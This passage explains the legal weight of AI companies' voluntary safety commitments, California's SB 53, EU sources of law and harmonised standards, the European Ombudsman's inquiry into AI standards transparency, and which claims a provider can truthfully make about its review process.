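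The accord is voluntary, so breaking the pledge is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so may annoy a government it also wants as a customer.

### When a company departs from its stated practice

A voluntary rule can have legal consequences once a company tells other people about it. After reports that employees were looking up people's journeys, Uber announced in 2014 that it closely monitored access to customer data. In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Uber of misleading its customers, alleging that it had stopped using its automated monitoring system within a year of the announcement and then rarely checked access for more than nine months. Uber settled and agreed to outside audits of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The FTC didn't have to show that a law required the monitoring, because it charged Uber with describing a practice that the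 company didn't keep up.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may weaken its framework, but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

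It therefore matters a great deal which document contains a review rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to California's SB 53 or to the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. OpenAI keeps it separate from the Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. If OpenAI includes its pre-release review in the governance framework, California can probably enforce it. If the review appears only in a blog post, OpenAI has more freedom to skip it, but SB 53 also prohibits false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

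The EU directive on unfair commercial practices treats codes of conduct similarly. A company can mislead consumers by breaking a code it claims to follow, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the breach is likely to affect what they buy. The directive protects consumers, so an employer that bought the CV tool would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

Under these rules, a company that publishes a detailed review policy takes on more legal risk than one that publishes nothing or only promises to "take safety seriously". SB 53 reduces this problem by making publication compulsory, but only for a few very large developers.

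| Practice | Who can check it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's review before staff use and release | OpenAI's board committee, and the four assessors if it falls within their agreed scope | OpenAI's leadership and board; California's attorney general, for anything in the framework that SB 53 requires |
| METR's access to Anthropic | METR, which can publish its findings with redactions | Mainly Anthropic itself, which can also end the access |
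| The four assessors at OpenAI | The assessors, within their agreed scope | Mainly OpenAI, through its own protocols |
| The White House accord | The auditors or evaluators that the companies choose, and the White House, which can ask for evidence | Probably nobody in court, though the government can apply political pressure |

Several organisations can now find out whether a developer follows its own review rules, but very few can enforce them.

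### Whose reading of an EU rule counts

A company also has to decide what a legal requirement means before designing a review to meet it. Suppose the CV tool's provider wants to know whether effective oversight under Article 14 requires letting recruiters see the full application next to each score. Five kinds of document might answer this, and they differ greatly in legal weight.

1. Judgments of the EU Court of Justice. The Court's reading of EU law binds national courts and authorities, as it did when the Court decided in SCHUFA that a credit score could itself be a decision. But the Court answers only when a case reaches it, usually because a national court has asked. Since the duties under Article 14 don't apply yet, a first judgment on them is probably years away.
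2. European Commission guidelines. These aren't binding. In *Expedia* (2012), a competition case, the Court held that a Commission notice didn't bind national authorities or courts. The Commission itself can't depart from its own guidelines without good reason, however, so they are most useful where it enforces the rules, as it does for general-purpose models.
3. National regulators' guides, such as the one from Spain's AESIA. A guide of this kind is a good indication of how one authority will approach a case. It gives a provider much less protection if an authority in Germany opens the investigation.
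4. Technical reports from standards bodies, such as CEN/CLC/TR 18347 from CEN and CENELEC. A technical report gives information instead of setting requirements. Under EU law, only a European standard that the Commission has requested can be a harmonised standard, so a provider that follows every page of a technical report gets no presumption of conformity.
5. Studies for public bodies. These have no legal force, though a company or a court may find their arguments convincing.

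This order reflects legal weight, not quality. A good study may analyse a question more carefully than a short passage in a guideline, and it may be the only document that covers the question.

The October 2026 study of risk responsibilities by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, is easy to overrate. It covers the commitment in the code of practice for general-purpose models that requires companies to decide who manages systemic risk. It explains how companies should interpret this commitment by examining its wording, context and purpose, much as a court would. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist.

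A company that works through the checklist will probably have clearer responsibilities and good evidence of care. But the study interprets a voluntary code, which is only one way to show compliance with the AI Act. The AI Office could find a company's arrangements inadequate even if the company has completed every item on the checklist, and the Court could later disagree with the AI Office.

### Two judgments on harmonised standards

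Harmonised standards are hard to place in this ranking because private organisations write them, but they have legal effects. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had put crushed rock from a supplier under a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. The builder sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court about the harmonised standard for such material.

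The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once its reference has been published in the Official Journal, so the Court can interpret it. Private bodies had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published the reference. The standard nevertheless remained voluntary.

The presumption of conformity helped manufacturers sell their products across the EU, but it didn't bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was good enough under sale-of-goods law. The same reasoning would probably apply to the insulin pump. If its maker followed a cited standard on human oversight and the alarms still reached doctors too late, the clinic could sue for breach of contract, and the presumption wouldn't decide the case.

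*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned access to the text of harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four of them, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the documents. The Court gave priority to people's interest in knowing the law.

The European Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It accepts a duty to disclose standards only after citation, so it doesn't apply the judgment to drafts, agendas, minutes or experts' contributions. It also says it must refuse access to this material because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. For the draft standard on human oversight, the right to request the text will therefore begin long after the comment period ends.

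Another reading is possible. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the Court hadn't taken a position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Another applicant could therefore still ask the courts to order their disclosure.

### The Ombudsman's request for more openness

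The letter was part of the inquiry that followed Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about AI standards. Anjinho (2025) opened the inquiry in September 2025 with a list of questions, including how the Commission could disclaim responsibility for the outcome when *James Elliott* required it to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it accepted this duty to monitor, but that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials observe the work of JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI standards, and can explain the law and warn about problems.

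The complainant had suggested applying the transparency rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, experts from companies that sell AI systems would have to leave, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge.

This is a good argument against excluding those experts, but a weak one against naming their employers. A pump maker's engineer may know more than anyone else about how quickly a doctor can respond to an alarm, but the engineer's employer also benefits if the standard allows a slower alarm. Someone who comments on the draft should be able to know both. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that somebody would first have to assess its effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

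The two standards bodies answered in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their rules keep working documents within the participating organisations. The bodies pointed to the open enquiry on each draft and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the work, but they don't show who proposed a particular clause.

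The European Ombudsman cleared the Commission of maladministration in November 2026. She found that it had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. She can't force the Commission to act on this advice, and as of early December neither the Commission nor the standards bodies appear to have responded publicly.

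### What a company can truthfully claim

The CV tool's provider could write this in its brochure, if it keeps to the rule:

"Before each update, an engineer who did not work on it tests the new version and can block its release; we set this rule ourselves, and no outside body has checked that we follow it."

The sales department will probably want to delete everything after the semicolon. The first half would still be true, but some customers would assume that somebody outside the company had checked. The word "each" makes the sentence false if the company released an update while the engineer was on holiday in April, so "nearly every update" would have been safer.

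The provider could not truthfully write this:

"Our internal review board has certified the tool's human oversight under the EU AI Act."

The provider can declare that its tool meets the Act, but "certified" suggests that an independent body has confirmed it.

It could not write this either:

"Our reviews follow CEN/CLC/TR 18347 and official Spanish guidance, which gives the tool a presumption of conformity with Article 14."

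Neither document can create a presumption of conformity, even if the provider follows both closely. If the Official Journal later cites a standard on human oversight and the provider applies it, the brochure should name that standard and the requirements it covers.
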